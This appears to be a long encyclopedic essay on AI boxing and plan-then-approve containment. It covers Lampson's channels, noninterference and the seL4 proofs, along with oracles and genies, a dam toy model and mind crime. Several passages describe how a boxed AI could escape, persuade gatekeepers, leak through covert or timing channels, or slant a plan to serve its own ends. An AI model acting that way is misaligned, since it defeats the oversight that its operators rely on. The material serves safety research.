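# Planning in isolation: forming an AI's plans in a sealed or simulated environment until they are approved

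## What is planning in isolation, and what is it meant to prevent?

Planning in isolation is a proposal for using very capable AI systems without trusting them first. The system works out a plan inside a sealed computing environment, people read the plan, and nobody acts on it until an authorized person approves it. The proposal belongs to a branch of AI safety research called boxing or containment, and people were already arguing about versions of it in 2002.

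An AI system that can both make plans and act on them may act before anyone has seen the plan. For most tasks this hardly matters, because people can fix mistakes afterwards. It matters when the action has an irreversible effect, meaning one that nobody can practically undo.

A plan can meet every condition its user wrote down and still be one the user would have stopped if they had seen it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes software that searches for any plan likely to satisfy a criterion. A powerful enough search may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who might interrupt the work. Bostrom thought the search methods of 2014 were far too weak to do this. One of his examples of the general pattern is an experiment in which researchers bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The beetles had fewer offspring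 and developed more slowly, as one might expect, but they also became more cannibalistic. If the researchers had seen a forecast of that result, they could have changed the experiment before starting it.

### Five steps and a dam

The proposed remedy has five steps:

1. Seal. Operators put the system in a box, or sandbox: a computing environment built so that what runs inside cannot affect, or can barely affect, anything outside.
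2. Plan. The system works on its task inside the box, with whatever information the operators loaded beforehand.
3. Release the plan. The finished plan leaves through the output channel, the intended route out of the box.
4. Ratify. An authorised person or body decides whether anyone may carry out the plan.
5. Carry out. Only now do people, or the system itself, act on it.

A government might ask an AI system to build a large dam below a valley that holds towns, farms and graveyards. Flooding the valley would be irreversible in the sense above, because draining the reservoir later would leave the valley full of silt and would not bring back the towns or the people who had moved away.

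Suppose first that there is no box, and that the system has a budget, the power to sign contracts and control of the gates. It could survey the river, hire the builders and close the gates without stopping, and the officials might not find out how high the dam is until the water has risen behind it.

With the five steps, technicians load river-flow records, geological surveys, census data and building law onto a machine with no network connection. The system drafts designs and tests them against floods and earthquakes in a world model, a learned or hand-built simulation that predicts the results of actions. Then one file comes out, containing drawings, a schedule, a budget and a forecast of the effects on the valley and the river downstream. Engineers at the ministry read it, and perhaps the towns and the parliament do too. If they dislike the site, they can send the task back, which takes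 some computing time and causes some delay. If the authority approves the plan, contractors build the dam and the valley floods.

Flooding the valley is as irreversible under this scheme as without it, but people now see the plan before they decide whether to carry it out. Releasing the plan to them can also have consequences. Once a few dozen people have read which valley it names, land prices there may move, and no ministry can make those readers forget. So the promise that nothing irreversible happens before approval holds only if one ignores the effects of people reading the plan.

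### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

How much difference planning in isolation makes depends on the kind of system being isolated. Bostrom distinguishes several "castes" of advanced AI. An oracle only answers questions. (His example of a narrow oracle is a pocket calculator, which Katja Grace (2014) repeats in *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on his book.) A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-range goals. Asked about the river, an oracle would say where a dam should go and how to build it. A genie would build the dam and stop. A sovereign would manage the region's water for the century and decide for itself whether a dam was needed.

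Bostrom counts boxing as fully applicable to oracles, partly applicable to genies that work in a limited space, and inapplicable to sovereigns, which cannot act at large from inside a box. But he points out that a genie or a sovereign could offer a preview, describing what it will do and what it expects to follow before it acts. A genie could also make its changes in stages and let people review each one. For sovereigns, he mentions preview together with "sponsor ratification", which requires approval from the sovereign's sponsor.

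A discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, sketches how this might work with a genie. The genie describes its plan and the probable consequences, people check them, the genie acts, and people look at the results before making the next request. But the article itself notes that a system can consult its users about an ambiguous order only if it recognises the order as ambiguous.

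Isolated planning also lets people preview a plan, but it relies on the sealed environment to make the AI wait for approval. A genie with a preview function and live connections to the world waits only because its designers built it to, and it may not wait if they built it badly. A sealed genie has no intended means of acting, however badly it was designed. Until its plan is approved, an oracle, a genie or a sovereign in the box can only hand over a plan, so from outside all three behave like oracles. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom comes close to this idea when he suggests that anyone prepared to contain a system by strong physical means might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions.

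Oracles, genies and sovereigns also differ in what happens after the authority approves a plan for a dam. An oracle stays sealed while people build the dam. Operators connect a genie to the construction equipment for that one job. Releasing a sovereign lets it go on making plans nobody has read, so approving its dam in effect approves the sovereign itself. The scheme fits sovereigns poorly because one approved plan is weak evidence about the many unapproved plans that follow.

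An AI that behaves like an oracle also has an oracle's drawbacks. Bostrom notes that an oracle can give its operator great power and offers only limited protection against foolish use. If a ministry wants the valley emptied for its own reasons, the AI will give it an effective plan for doing so. Partly for this reason, Bostrom declined to rank oracles as simply the safest kind of AI, although they are the kind best suited to a box.

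The likeness is only on the outside. Grace reprints an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, who argues that a powerful system needs goals even if it only answers questions. It needs them to decide what to learn, how to think, and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. If he is right, a sovereign in a box still has its long-range goals while it plans the dam, and it may plan the dam to suit them.

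### What the proposal assumes about the machine

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, is the fullest early treatment of a sealed question-answering AI. The paper assumes that the AI runs on one physical substrate, so there is a particular object to seal and switch off. It also assumes that operators can easily reset the AI, which lets them repeat a question without the AI remembering the first attempt. Finally, it assumes that the AI can read a stored body of background information but cannot alter it, and does not need to send queries outside.

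The dam case depends on all three assumptions. If the planner ran as many copies in several data centres, the technicians would have to specify which copies they had sealed. If they could not reset the planner after the ministry rejected its first design, it could use what it had learned about the ministry's preferences when it wrote the next. And if it needed fresh river readings every hour, it would need a live connection, which could also carry other information in or out.

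Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also divide control methods into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. Bostrom's book calls the first kind capability control and the second motivation selection. A box is a form of capability control, so it would restrain hostile and friendly planners alike, but it would not make a hostile planner friendly.

In practice the two families get mixed, because a system is easier to confine when it has no incentive to leave. Arbital's *Boxed AI* counts both as parts of boxing theory, which covers the building of sandboxes, the ways a system might exploit the remaining channels, and the attempt to design preferences that give the system no incentive to reach outside the box or manipulate its operators. Both families are available for an oracle. For a sovereign, which acts in the world, Bostrom thinks motivation selection is nearly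 the only option. This is one reason to keep a system as an oracle for as long as possible, since confinement may still work if the attempt to shape its goals has failed.

### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky (2002) was already arguing against this proposal on a web page about what he called the AI-Box experiment. The page begins with an imagined conversation in which one speaker suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they feel sure that it is safe. The other replies that the strength of the box doesn't matter, since an AI much smarter than a human would talk the programmers into opening it. Yudkowsky tried this out in two role-plays that year, playing the AI himself, and described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

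Under the rules he wrote afterwards, the person playing the AI wins only if the human gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device does not count, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. That restriction is fair for the claim he was testing, but it matters for the dam because isolated planning is a procedure for accepting blueprints. The role-plays therefore excluded the one route that the procedure leaves open on purpose.

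Two years later, Yudkowsky proposed a design of his own in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and would then act on the answer. Bostrom later called this kind of AI a sovereign. Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before they set the AI irrevocably in motion. They might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the forecast and return a single bit, 1 or 0, which is the simplest form of ratification.

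He was torn about such a veto. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might well have vetoed it. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and perhaps wondered whether abolition was wise if it led there. Any future better than the present will contain something that horrifies people now, and it isn't clear that people in the past should have a veto. But his general safety rule was to trust no part of such a system until you have seen it work better than you do. He left open whether the design would need a Last Judge, and added that one would be hard to set up safely.

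The objection is weaker for a dam, because the reviewers have roughly the same moral views as the people who will drink the water. But it does show that a ratifier can go wrong by refusing, and that the harm done by a refusal depends on what is on offer. A region that turns down a good dam goes without the electricity for some years and can ask again, while a Last Judge who shut down a good future out of culture shock might not get another forecast to review.

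In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed containment in connection with the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. His ideal was a "leakproof" singularity, in which people build and study the early systems in virtual worlds from which nothing can escape. Chalmers saw that this ideal defeats itself, because a system nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets out information that affects the observers. Designers can therefore only choose what gets out and how much.

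Chalmers also wanted the system to receive as little information as possible about human beings, because a system that can model human psychology can work out what would persuade its keepers to release it. This restriction is a problem for the dam planner, because nobody can plan the resettlement of a valley without knowing who lives there, what they own and what they would accept in exchange. A planner for real-world tasks will usually need to know a good deal about people, and the read-only library that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom allow would have to contain that information.

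Later work defined the problem more exactly and had modest aims. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise Chalmers's puzzle as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. He claimed that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefit from the system's intelligence. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) focused on containing a system during testing. Prudent developers will test a powerful system thoroughly before they use it, but testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be dangerous, so they need somewhere to hold the system during the tests.

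### Four ways the remedy can fail

According to Arbital, the central difficulty of boxing is that the AI's remaining channel to the outside must be useless for manipulating the operators yet carry information that affects larger events. A plan for a dam raises this difficulty because it is a long, detailed message that people are meant to act on. Even after the box is built and the reviewers are appointed, the five steps can fail in four ways.

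The isolated environment may leak information. The system might send information out through a covert channel, which is a route not meant for communication. Information might also cross the boundary, in either direction, through a side channel, which is an unintended physical or timing trace. If the planner can reach a contractor this way, digging may start before the ministry has finished reading the draft plan.

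Even if isolation keeps an AI from acting on the outside world while it plans, the plan itself may serve the AI's ends once people carry it out. An AI planning a dam, for example, might have a stake in the outcome. It could make every alternative to its preferred valley look reckless, or specify gates that only a system like itself can run. Officials would then approve the plan freely and carry it out themselves. They can reduce this risk by limiting how much the AI can write, but a very short plan would have too little detail to be useful.

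Reviewers can approve a plan by mistake even if the AI is not scheming. An honest plan may disclose on page nine hundred that a fault line runs under the eastern abutment, but the reviewers may not read that far or may not understand what it implies. Previews have the same weakness because, as Grace objects, a system that is wrong about what people value may not know which details to point out.

Last, the plan may transfer badly, meaning that it works less well in the real world than in the simulation. Even with a perfect seal, an honest planner and careful reviewers, the real river could carry twice as much silt as the simulated one, and the engineers would discover this only some years after the valley had been flooded.

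## When is it worth planning in isolation before acting?

Isolated planning takes time and money. While the ministry's engineers review the plan, the region goes without the dam's electricity, and it may never get that electricity if they reject the plan. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends partly on what the ministry can learn before it floods the valley. Economists developed a theory of such waits in the 1970s, partly by studying the case of a dam.

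### What waiting is worth

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, asked whether Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River in the American Northwest, should stay wild or hold a hydroelectric project. Analysts usually valued such a project by how much cheaper its power was than the best alternative at the date of construction. But over a dam's long life, newer power stations keep making the alternative cheaper, so the saving shrinks while demand for wilderness grows. Since nobody can undo the dam, it can be right to leave the canyon alone even when a dam would be worth more than the wilderness this year, if the wilderness would be worth more later. Krutilla, who testified in the controversy over the canyon, also argued that people can develop a preserved landscape later but cannot reverse the development, as Resources for the Future's *Considering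 John Krutilla and the Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (2016) recounts.

This is a reason to refuse a dam, but not in itself a reason to wait. If everybody already knows that the dam's advantage will shrink, another year of study changes nothing. Fisher and his colleagues therefore concluded that the Hells Canyon project should go ahead immediately, if at all. Waiting has a value of its own when the future is uncertain and more information about it will arrive. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. The economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

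The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, shows what it can be worth to find out more before choosing. In its example, people can keep a forest or convert it to farmland, but don't yet know how valuable the forest is. Keeping it yields 320 in total if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Converting it later yields 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, someone who has to choose in advance does best to keep the forest, for an average of 190. Someone who can find out first will keep a valuable forest and convert an ordinary one, for an average of 230, so finding out first is worth 40.

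Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Write E for the expected value, meaning the average weighted by probability. The value of being able to learn before choosing is then

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the result for someone who picks whichever option looks better on average. The difference can't be negative, because a person with more information can always ignore it, but the difference is zero if the same option would be best whatever the facts are. As Fisher puts it, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

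The value of waiting to learn more can be large even when development has the higher expected benefit. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote Mexican mountain range and might allow breeders to develop a perennial crop. Developing the land had expected future benefits of $3.11 billion, compared with $0.76 billion for preserving it. The chance to learn more before deciding was still worth $328 million, so development is worthwhile only if its immediate gain exceeds the immediate gain from preservation by more than $328 million. Estimates from real cases are scarce. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

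Fisher and Hanemann's theory assumes that people can learn without developing the land first. Botanists, for example, can study a wild grass without ploughing up its habitat. Engineers can likewise check a dam's flood calculations or find an error in its survey while the valley is still dry. But however long they plan, they may have to fill the reservoir to learn how the rock behaves under its full weight.

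### A small model of the dam

A toy model shows when a review is worth its price. It is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real dam. A plan is bad with probability p. A good plan yields a benefit B when people carry it out, and a bad one costs L. Reviewers catch a bad plan with probability s and pass a good one with probability g, and the delay costs d. The ministry's three choices are then worth:

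- Act at once: (1−p)B − pL
- Act after review, if the plan passes: (1−p)gB − p(1−s)L − d
- Never act: 0

Suppose one plan in twenty is bad (p = 0.05), and a bad dam does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good (B = 100, L = 10,000). Reviewers catch 80% of bad plans and pass 90% of good ones, and the delay reduces the value by 5. The expected value of acting at once is 95 − 500 = −405, and that of acting after review is 85.5 − 100 − 5 = −19.5. Review removes about 95% of the expected loss, but the expected value is still negative, so the ministry shouldn't build the dam.

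The review was worth 385.5 only in comparison with acting at once, which a ministry free to refuse would never have done, since acting at once is worth −405 and refusing is worth 0. The ministry should still refuse after the review, because about 1.2% of the plans that pass are bad, and with these stakes a plan is worth carrying out only if its chance of being bad is below about 1%. No verdict from these reviewers could change the right decision, so the quasi-option value of their work is zero, and the delay leaves the ministry 5 worse off than if it had refused at the start.

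The review does earn its cost when the plans are somewhat better to begin with. Only p changes in this table:

| Chance that the plan is bad | Act at once | Act after review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 82.9 | Act at once |
| 1% | −1 | 64.1 | Act after review |
| 5% | −405 | −19.5 | Never act |

With these numbers, review is the best choice when between about 0.2% and 4% of plans are bad. Below that range, reviewers mostly delay good dams, and above it, they approve too many bad ones. This is a problem for isolated planning, whose appeal is that it might let people use a planner they don't trust. A ministry that doesn't know whether one plan in a thousand or one in twenty is bad can't tell which row of the table applies.

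Better review widens the range. At p = 5%, the ministry breaks even if the reviewers catch about 84% of bad plans instead of 80%. A second panel with the same success rates and another delay cost of 5 would raise the value of acting from −19.5 to about +47 if the panels made their mistakes independently. If both panels overlooked the same fault line, the second would add its delay cost without any benefit.

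The case for review also depends on the loss being large, and the model represents irreversibility by the size of that loss. Suppose the plan is for a temporary barrier that workers can remove, so the loss from a bad plan is 200 instead of 10,000. Even at p = 5%, acting at once is then worth 85 and acting after review is worth 78.5, so it would be better to build the barrier and fix it if it went wrong.

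### When planning itself can cause the loss

So far, planning has been harmless in the model. Suppose instead there is a small chance, ℓ, that running the planner itself causes the catastrophe, for instance by getting a message out of the box. This subtracts ℓL from the value of acting after review. If ℓ is 1%, the value falls by 100, from −19.5 to −119.5.

Better reviewers can't make up for this, because the damage happens before they see a plan. At p = 5%, reviewers who caught every bad plan and passed 90% of good ones would leave the ministry at 80.5 − 100 = −19.5. Refusing the plan no longer gets the ministry back to 0 either. Refusal is worth −105 once the ministry has run the planner and waited for the review, and it gets 0 only if it never switches the planner on.

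Repeated runs make a leak much more likely. If each run has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, concludes that people should use a boxed system of human-level generality only a limited number of times. Each use, or "tick", could be one answer from an oracle. A self-driving car makes a decision every second and may need to make fewer than one fatal error in billions of decisions. But solving a few hard problems might take only a thousand answers. If each answer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through all thousand without one is about 90%.

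Turchin would also use the ticks for tasks that reduce the need for more of them. An oracle could write a narrow program that searches for drugs, so that the oracle runs only once. A ministry could ask its planner for a program that schedules water releases, then run that program for decades without consulting the planner again. The program would still need review, since a flaw could do damage every year.

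In expected-value terms, the purpose of each run matters more than the number of runs. If the benefits of one run exceed its risks, the same is true of a hundred such runs. But the first few questions people put to a very capable planner are likely to be the most valuable, while a leak may be no less likely for a trivial question than for an important one. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 1 per run in the model's units. That is small compared with the value of a dam worth 100, but too large to accept for the wording of a press release.

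The 63% also depends on the runs being independent. If the uncertainty is whether the box has a fatal design flaw, a hundred runs might be hardly riskier than one. But a planner that remembers earlier runs could get better at finding a way out, and operators tend to get careless when nothing goes wrong. Turchin thinks that the chance of failure grows with time, and that any containment system will eventually break if millions of AIs run for years.

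The estimate of ℓ is the weakest part of this analysis. Turchin gives isolation alone about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, but lists about thirty safety measures that operators could combine. If each measure fails nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, they all fail about 4% of the time. A planner that tried to get out in one run out of four would then have a leak chance of roughly 1%, as in the example. But independence is hard to believe, since an AI that can defeat ten measures can probably defeat an eleventh. Turchin accepts something like this for very capable systems, and considers an oracle far beyond human intelligence unsafe to run even once, in which case rationing its use can't help.

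### What delay costs

The model sets the loss from delay at 5, which may be much too low. If the river floods the towns downstream every few years, people may drown during the review, and those deaths are as irreversible as the flooding of the valley. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but warming continues in the meantime and causes damage, some of it irreversible. Quasi-option value still applies, but the loss from waiting has to include the harm that waiting allows. When one plan in a hundred is bad, review in the model is worthwhile until the loss from delay reaches about 69.

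Reviewing takes longer as people use the system for more things. In the comments beneath Arbital's article on task-directed AI, one participant objects that such an AI needs a human in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. If the humans need AI advice to make those decisions, and the advisers need human decisions in turn, the effort could grow exponentially. The participant instead proposes a system that asks a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would have said. The reply is that a strong search for plans people are predicted to accept may find one that would kill them and that they would accept by mistake. Predicted approval would save reviewers a great deal of reading, but nobody would have checked most of the plans.

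Turchin argues that effective boxing gives an advantage to less careful projects, because a boxed AI can't get far enough ahead of other AIs to stop them. Turchin also expects a full containment system to take hundreds or even thousands of people years to build, cost billions of dollars, and be at risk of becoming obsolete immediately. Competing companies probably couldn't afford that, though a single international project might.

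A rival can lower the value of refusal. In the case where p = 5% and there are no leaks, a neighbouring country might build its own dam from an unreviewed plan if the ministry doesn't build first. The neighbour would keep the benefits, but a failure would do the ministry's country the full 10,000 of damage. If the neighbour is certain to build, refusal is worth −500 instead of 0, so acting after review, at −19.5, is better. Even a 4% chance that the neighbour builds would make acting after review slightly better, because refusal would then be worth −20. Both comparisons assume that the ministry's dam would prevent the neighbour's.

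Skipping the review is much harder to justify. Acting at once is still worth −405, and the ministry should prefer it only if there is roughly a four-in-five chance that the neighbour will finish first during the review. So with these numbers, worry about rivals easily justifies building a dam the ministry would otherwise refuse, but rarely justifies building it without review. Each country can reason this way about the other, and they could end up with a dam that neither would have wanted on its own. Both would do better under an agreement to wait, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

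A good box could also lead people to take more risks. Turchin thinks those who trust their containment may run more dangerous experiments, just as a helmet can lead riders to go faster. In the model's terms, they would be raising p and ℓ because they believed they had already dealt with both.

### Harm inside a perfect box

Even if nothing leaks, planning could harm people simulated inside the machine. To plan the resettlement of the valley, the planner has to predict how people will respond to offers of money, land or a flat in the city. If it predicts this by simulating them in enough detail, the simulations might be moral patients, meaning beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. Bostrom calls such harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) gives an example from Bostrom's book in which an AI simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys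 them.

If that can happen, sealing the environment doesn't prevent every irreversible effect before approval. The simulated people would live and die before the reviewers saw the plan. Sending the plan back for another draft might create and destroy another set of them, even though it seems like an easy precaution.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* explains how a planner might create sentient models of people without anybody intending it. Astronomers deduced the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which required a model that followed a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. An AI looking for the most accurate predictions of human behaviour may be driven towards similarly detailed models of people. Such a model would have to predict what a person says when asked whether they are conscious, and it might produce the answer "yes" for much the same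 reasons the person does. It could be a person even if it weren't a copy of anyone in particular. An AI might also consider millions or trillions of such models and discard the ones that predict badly. Yudkowsky lists other routes to mind crime, including detailed models of alien civilisations and parts of the AI's own program that turn out to be sentient.

Good predictions don't have to be simulations, however. A statistical model can estimate how many households will accept an offer, and hardly anyone would call it a person. Yudkowsky considers a similar objection, that a model's abstractions would keep it from being conscious, and replies that nobody knows that. This seems right, but our ignorance doesn't show that an ordinary planning task is likely to create a person. For the dam, coarse forecasts may well be good enough, though the worry gets stronger the more exactly the ministry wants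 to know what each family will do.

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy is a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI would apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for any person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model is not a person and the AI may run it. A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition but forbid every model. A useful test has to clear models complex enough to predict human behaviour, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test.

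One of his readers asked whether personhood is a yes-or-no matter, since most people care somewhat about a dog and less about a fly. Another suggested that something like pleasure might be what matters morally, and that persons are only where it happens to occur. In either case, a test for persons could clear a model that suffers. Butnaru added that testing a program must not itself be a mind crime, which rules out running the program to see what it is like.

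If we asked the AI to work out the test for us, Yudkowsky argues, it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious, and it would need the test to do that safely. Another reader wondered whether an AI that had to throw out hypotheses could still reason properly. Yudkowsky accepted the reasonable reply that the AI need only avoid running the forbidden simulations and can still reason about them in the abstract. It remains unclear how well the AI would predict people under that restriction.

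The planner could instead be what Arbital calls a "behaviorist genie", which would understand the material world very well but model human minds only in very limited ways, or not at all. Such a system could design the dam wall, the spillway and the turbines, and leave the resettlement to people. It would also know less about how to influence its reviewers, as Chalmers wanted.

But a planner that knows nothing about people may not notice that its access road cuts a village off from its fields, or that this matters to anyone. The same participant in the Arbital discussion doubts that an AI can carry out instructions well without being good at predicting its user, since it has to guess what the user would count as harm. The other side answers that a cautious system could avoid all needless side effects and report the large ones for people to judge, without knowing which of them people would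 mind. That sounds workable for a turbine, but a dam has an enormous number of side effects, and the planner would have to decide which to report. The ban also needs a limit on detail. Designers could set it far below anything that might be a person, which is easier than finding the exact boundary, but the planner would then be worse at every task involving people.

The planner might also be a moral patient. If it has experiences, resetting it between runs might be something like a death. The harm would then grow with the number of drafts a cautious ministry requests.

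There are several reasons to doubt this. The planner may have no experiences at all. If it has them, losing the memory of one run while the underlying program survives may be closer to forgetting an afternoon than to dying. And if death is bad because it frustrates a wish to keep living, a planner without that wish might lose little or nothing. These reasons don't settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about what makes a being conscious and what makes it the same being over time. The last reason also depends on what the planner wants, which its operators may not know.

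But the ministry doesn't have to settle it before the first run. Operators can save the planner's final state before they reset the machine. The next run still starts without the old memories, and if people later come to think that the planner mattered morally, they can consider what they owe it. Krutilla's point about landscapes also applies, since operators can delete a saved state later but can't recover a deleted one. Storage costs money, and a thief who copied the files would have the planner outside the sealed environment, so the ministry would have to guard the archive as carefully as the machine.

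## Can a running computation be cut off from the world?

The toy model of the dam used a guess for ℓ, the chance that the planner leaks. Whether engineers can make ℓ small is an old question in computer security, where researchers have been trying to seal in untrusted programs since the early 1970s. They have prevented some kinds of leak much more successfully than others.

### Lampson's three channels

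*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can notice wrong answers, but will probably never know if the program passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A solution has to work for any program, including one written to leak.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the confined program can write to and someone outside can read, at once or later. Legitimate channels are messages the program is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services, in which it could encode extra information. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how busy the program keeps the machine.

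The dam planner has all of these channels. It might leave notes in a temporary file that a backup system later copies elsewhere. Its plan is a legitimate channel, and so is the record of how much computing time it used. It could also vary its workload in a pattern that another program on the same machine would detect.

The leaks would stop if the confined program never called any other program, but Lampson thought such total isolation impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The customer has to trust the core of the operating system to close the storage channels. For the other two kinds of channel, he proposed "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. If the planner could choose the second at which it finished during a 30-day run, it would have 2,592,000 options, so its choice would carry log₂(2,592,000), or about 21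 bits. If the technicians always release the file at the end of day 30, the timing carries no information. They can't mask the plan in the same way, because the ministry would have to fix its contents beforehand, and it needs the planner to produce them.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also expected masking to be inefficient, since it may mean slowing the program down, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit its rate instead. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". It would require giving each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity,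 and it was unclear whether that was possible when users also have a sense of time outside the system.

### Noninterference

A list of channels leaves out any that its writer didn't think of. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) avoids the need for a list by defining security by its result. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

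To state this formally, treat the computer as a machine that changes state whenever somebody gives it a command. Let w be any sequence of commands from all its users, including the confined program. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with the confined program's commands deleted, and let view(w, u) be what an outsider u sees after the machine has carried out w. The program does not interfere with outsiders if

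view(w, u) = view(purge(w), u)

for every sequence w and every outsider u. Applied to the dam, this means that contractors see exactly what they would have seen if the planner had never issued a command.

Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a method, based on a later theorem by Goguen and Meseguer, that needs only conditions on single steps. It starts by deciding which states of the machine look alike to a given outsider. Engineers then have to prove that:

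- an outsider who gives the same command in two states that look alike gets the same output;
- the same command, given in two states that look alike, leads to states that still look alike;
- a command from the confined program leads to a state that looks the same to the outsider as the state before it.

Comparing two copies of the machine shows why this is enough. One copy receives every command, and the other receives only the outsiders' commands. They start out identical. A command from the planner reaches only the first copy and changes nothing an outsider can see. A command from an outsider reaches both copies and leaves them looking alike to outsiders. So an outsider always sees the same output from both.

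The definition is too strict for isolated planning, because the plan is supposed to affect the ministry and, through it, the contractors. Rushby's report deals with policies that allow this kind of indirect influence. Under such a policy, the planner may influence the reviewers and the reviewers may influence the contractors, but the planner may not influence the contractors directly. The planner's actions can then affect the contractors only if the reviewers act afterwards, which is roughly how ratification works. Rushby remarks, about a similar arrangement for encrypting messages, that specifying what the go-between must do is a separate problem. A ministry could therefore prove that nothing reaches the contractors except through its reviewers, even if those reviewers approve everything.

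The definition also depends on what view(w, u) includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains all the information the system gives its users. They say that people can presumably learn things in other ways, but they don't try to describe those. If the model includes screens and files but leaves out heat and noise, a machine can satisfy the equation and still leak information through its cooling fans.

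### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs when. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) gave a computer-checked proof of a version of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that all programs running on the kernel were malicious and working together, and that the attacker knew the whole system's code. The work took about 51 person-months, in addition to about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel meets its specification.

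The result partly answers Lampson's doubt about finding every channel, because the proof fails if there is any leak within the mathematical model, even one nobody had thought of. While working on the proof, the team found channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gives up its reference might be able to tell whether another program still holds one. The team closed this channel with a rule about how to set up the system.

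According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in seL4's verified code in more than 15 years, though people have found small defects in every class of unverified code around it, including the code that starts the machine. The Foundation has also completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors.

The proofs assume that the processor works as the model predicts, so they do not apply if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory. They also assume that no other device misbehaves while reading or writing memory directly. The confidentiality proof further assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says is false. The proof therefore rules out leaks only through the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

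Timing matters because programs that take turns on a processor also share its caches, small memories that speed up repeated work, so what one program does can change how fast the next one runs. Murray and colleagues thought nobody could fully rule out such timing channels on modern commodity hardware. Ten years later, in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) showed how this might be done with a scheme called time protection. The kernel clears the processor's internal state when it switches between programs, gives each program its own part of the larger caches, and makes every switch last as long as the slowest one could. They proved that this stops the leaks if the kernel and the hardware meet certain requirements.

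The requirements are demanding. The proof covers a single processor core, and mainstream Intel-type and Arm processors have internal state that no documented instruction can clear. Other researchers have added a suitable instruction to an open-source processor, using 0.4% more silicon. Buckley and colleagues also found that a countermeasure in the original version of time protection did not put the cache into a predictable state, although its designers had claimed it did. The seL4 part of the work is unfinished. Sison (2026) says the effort relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, and adds that the properties proved so far do not quite match what developers would expect from reading the seL4 manual.

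It is hard to see these proofs covering a very capable planner any time soon. Such a system would probably run on thousands of chips at once, many of them graphics processors that read and write memory directly. A more realistic use for seL4 would be a small gateway computer that passes the finished plan to the ministry and nothing else. Even one-way delivery is difficult, though. Buckley and colleagues point out that the time it takes to send a notification can depend on the state of the receiver's memory, so the sender learns something about the receiver. New mechanisms to prevent this were the subject of a talk in September 2026, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?*

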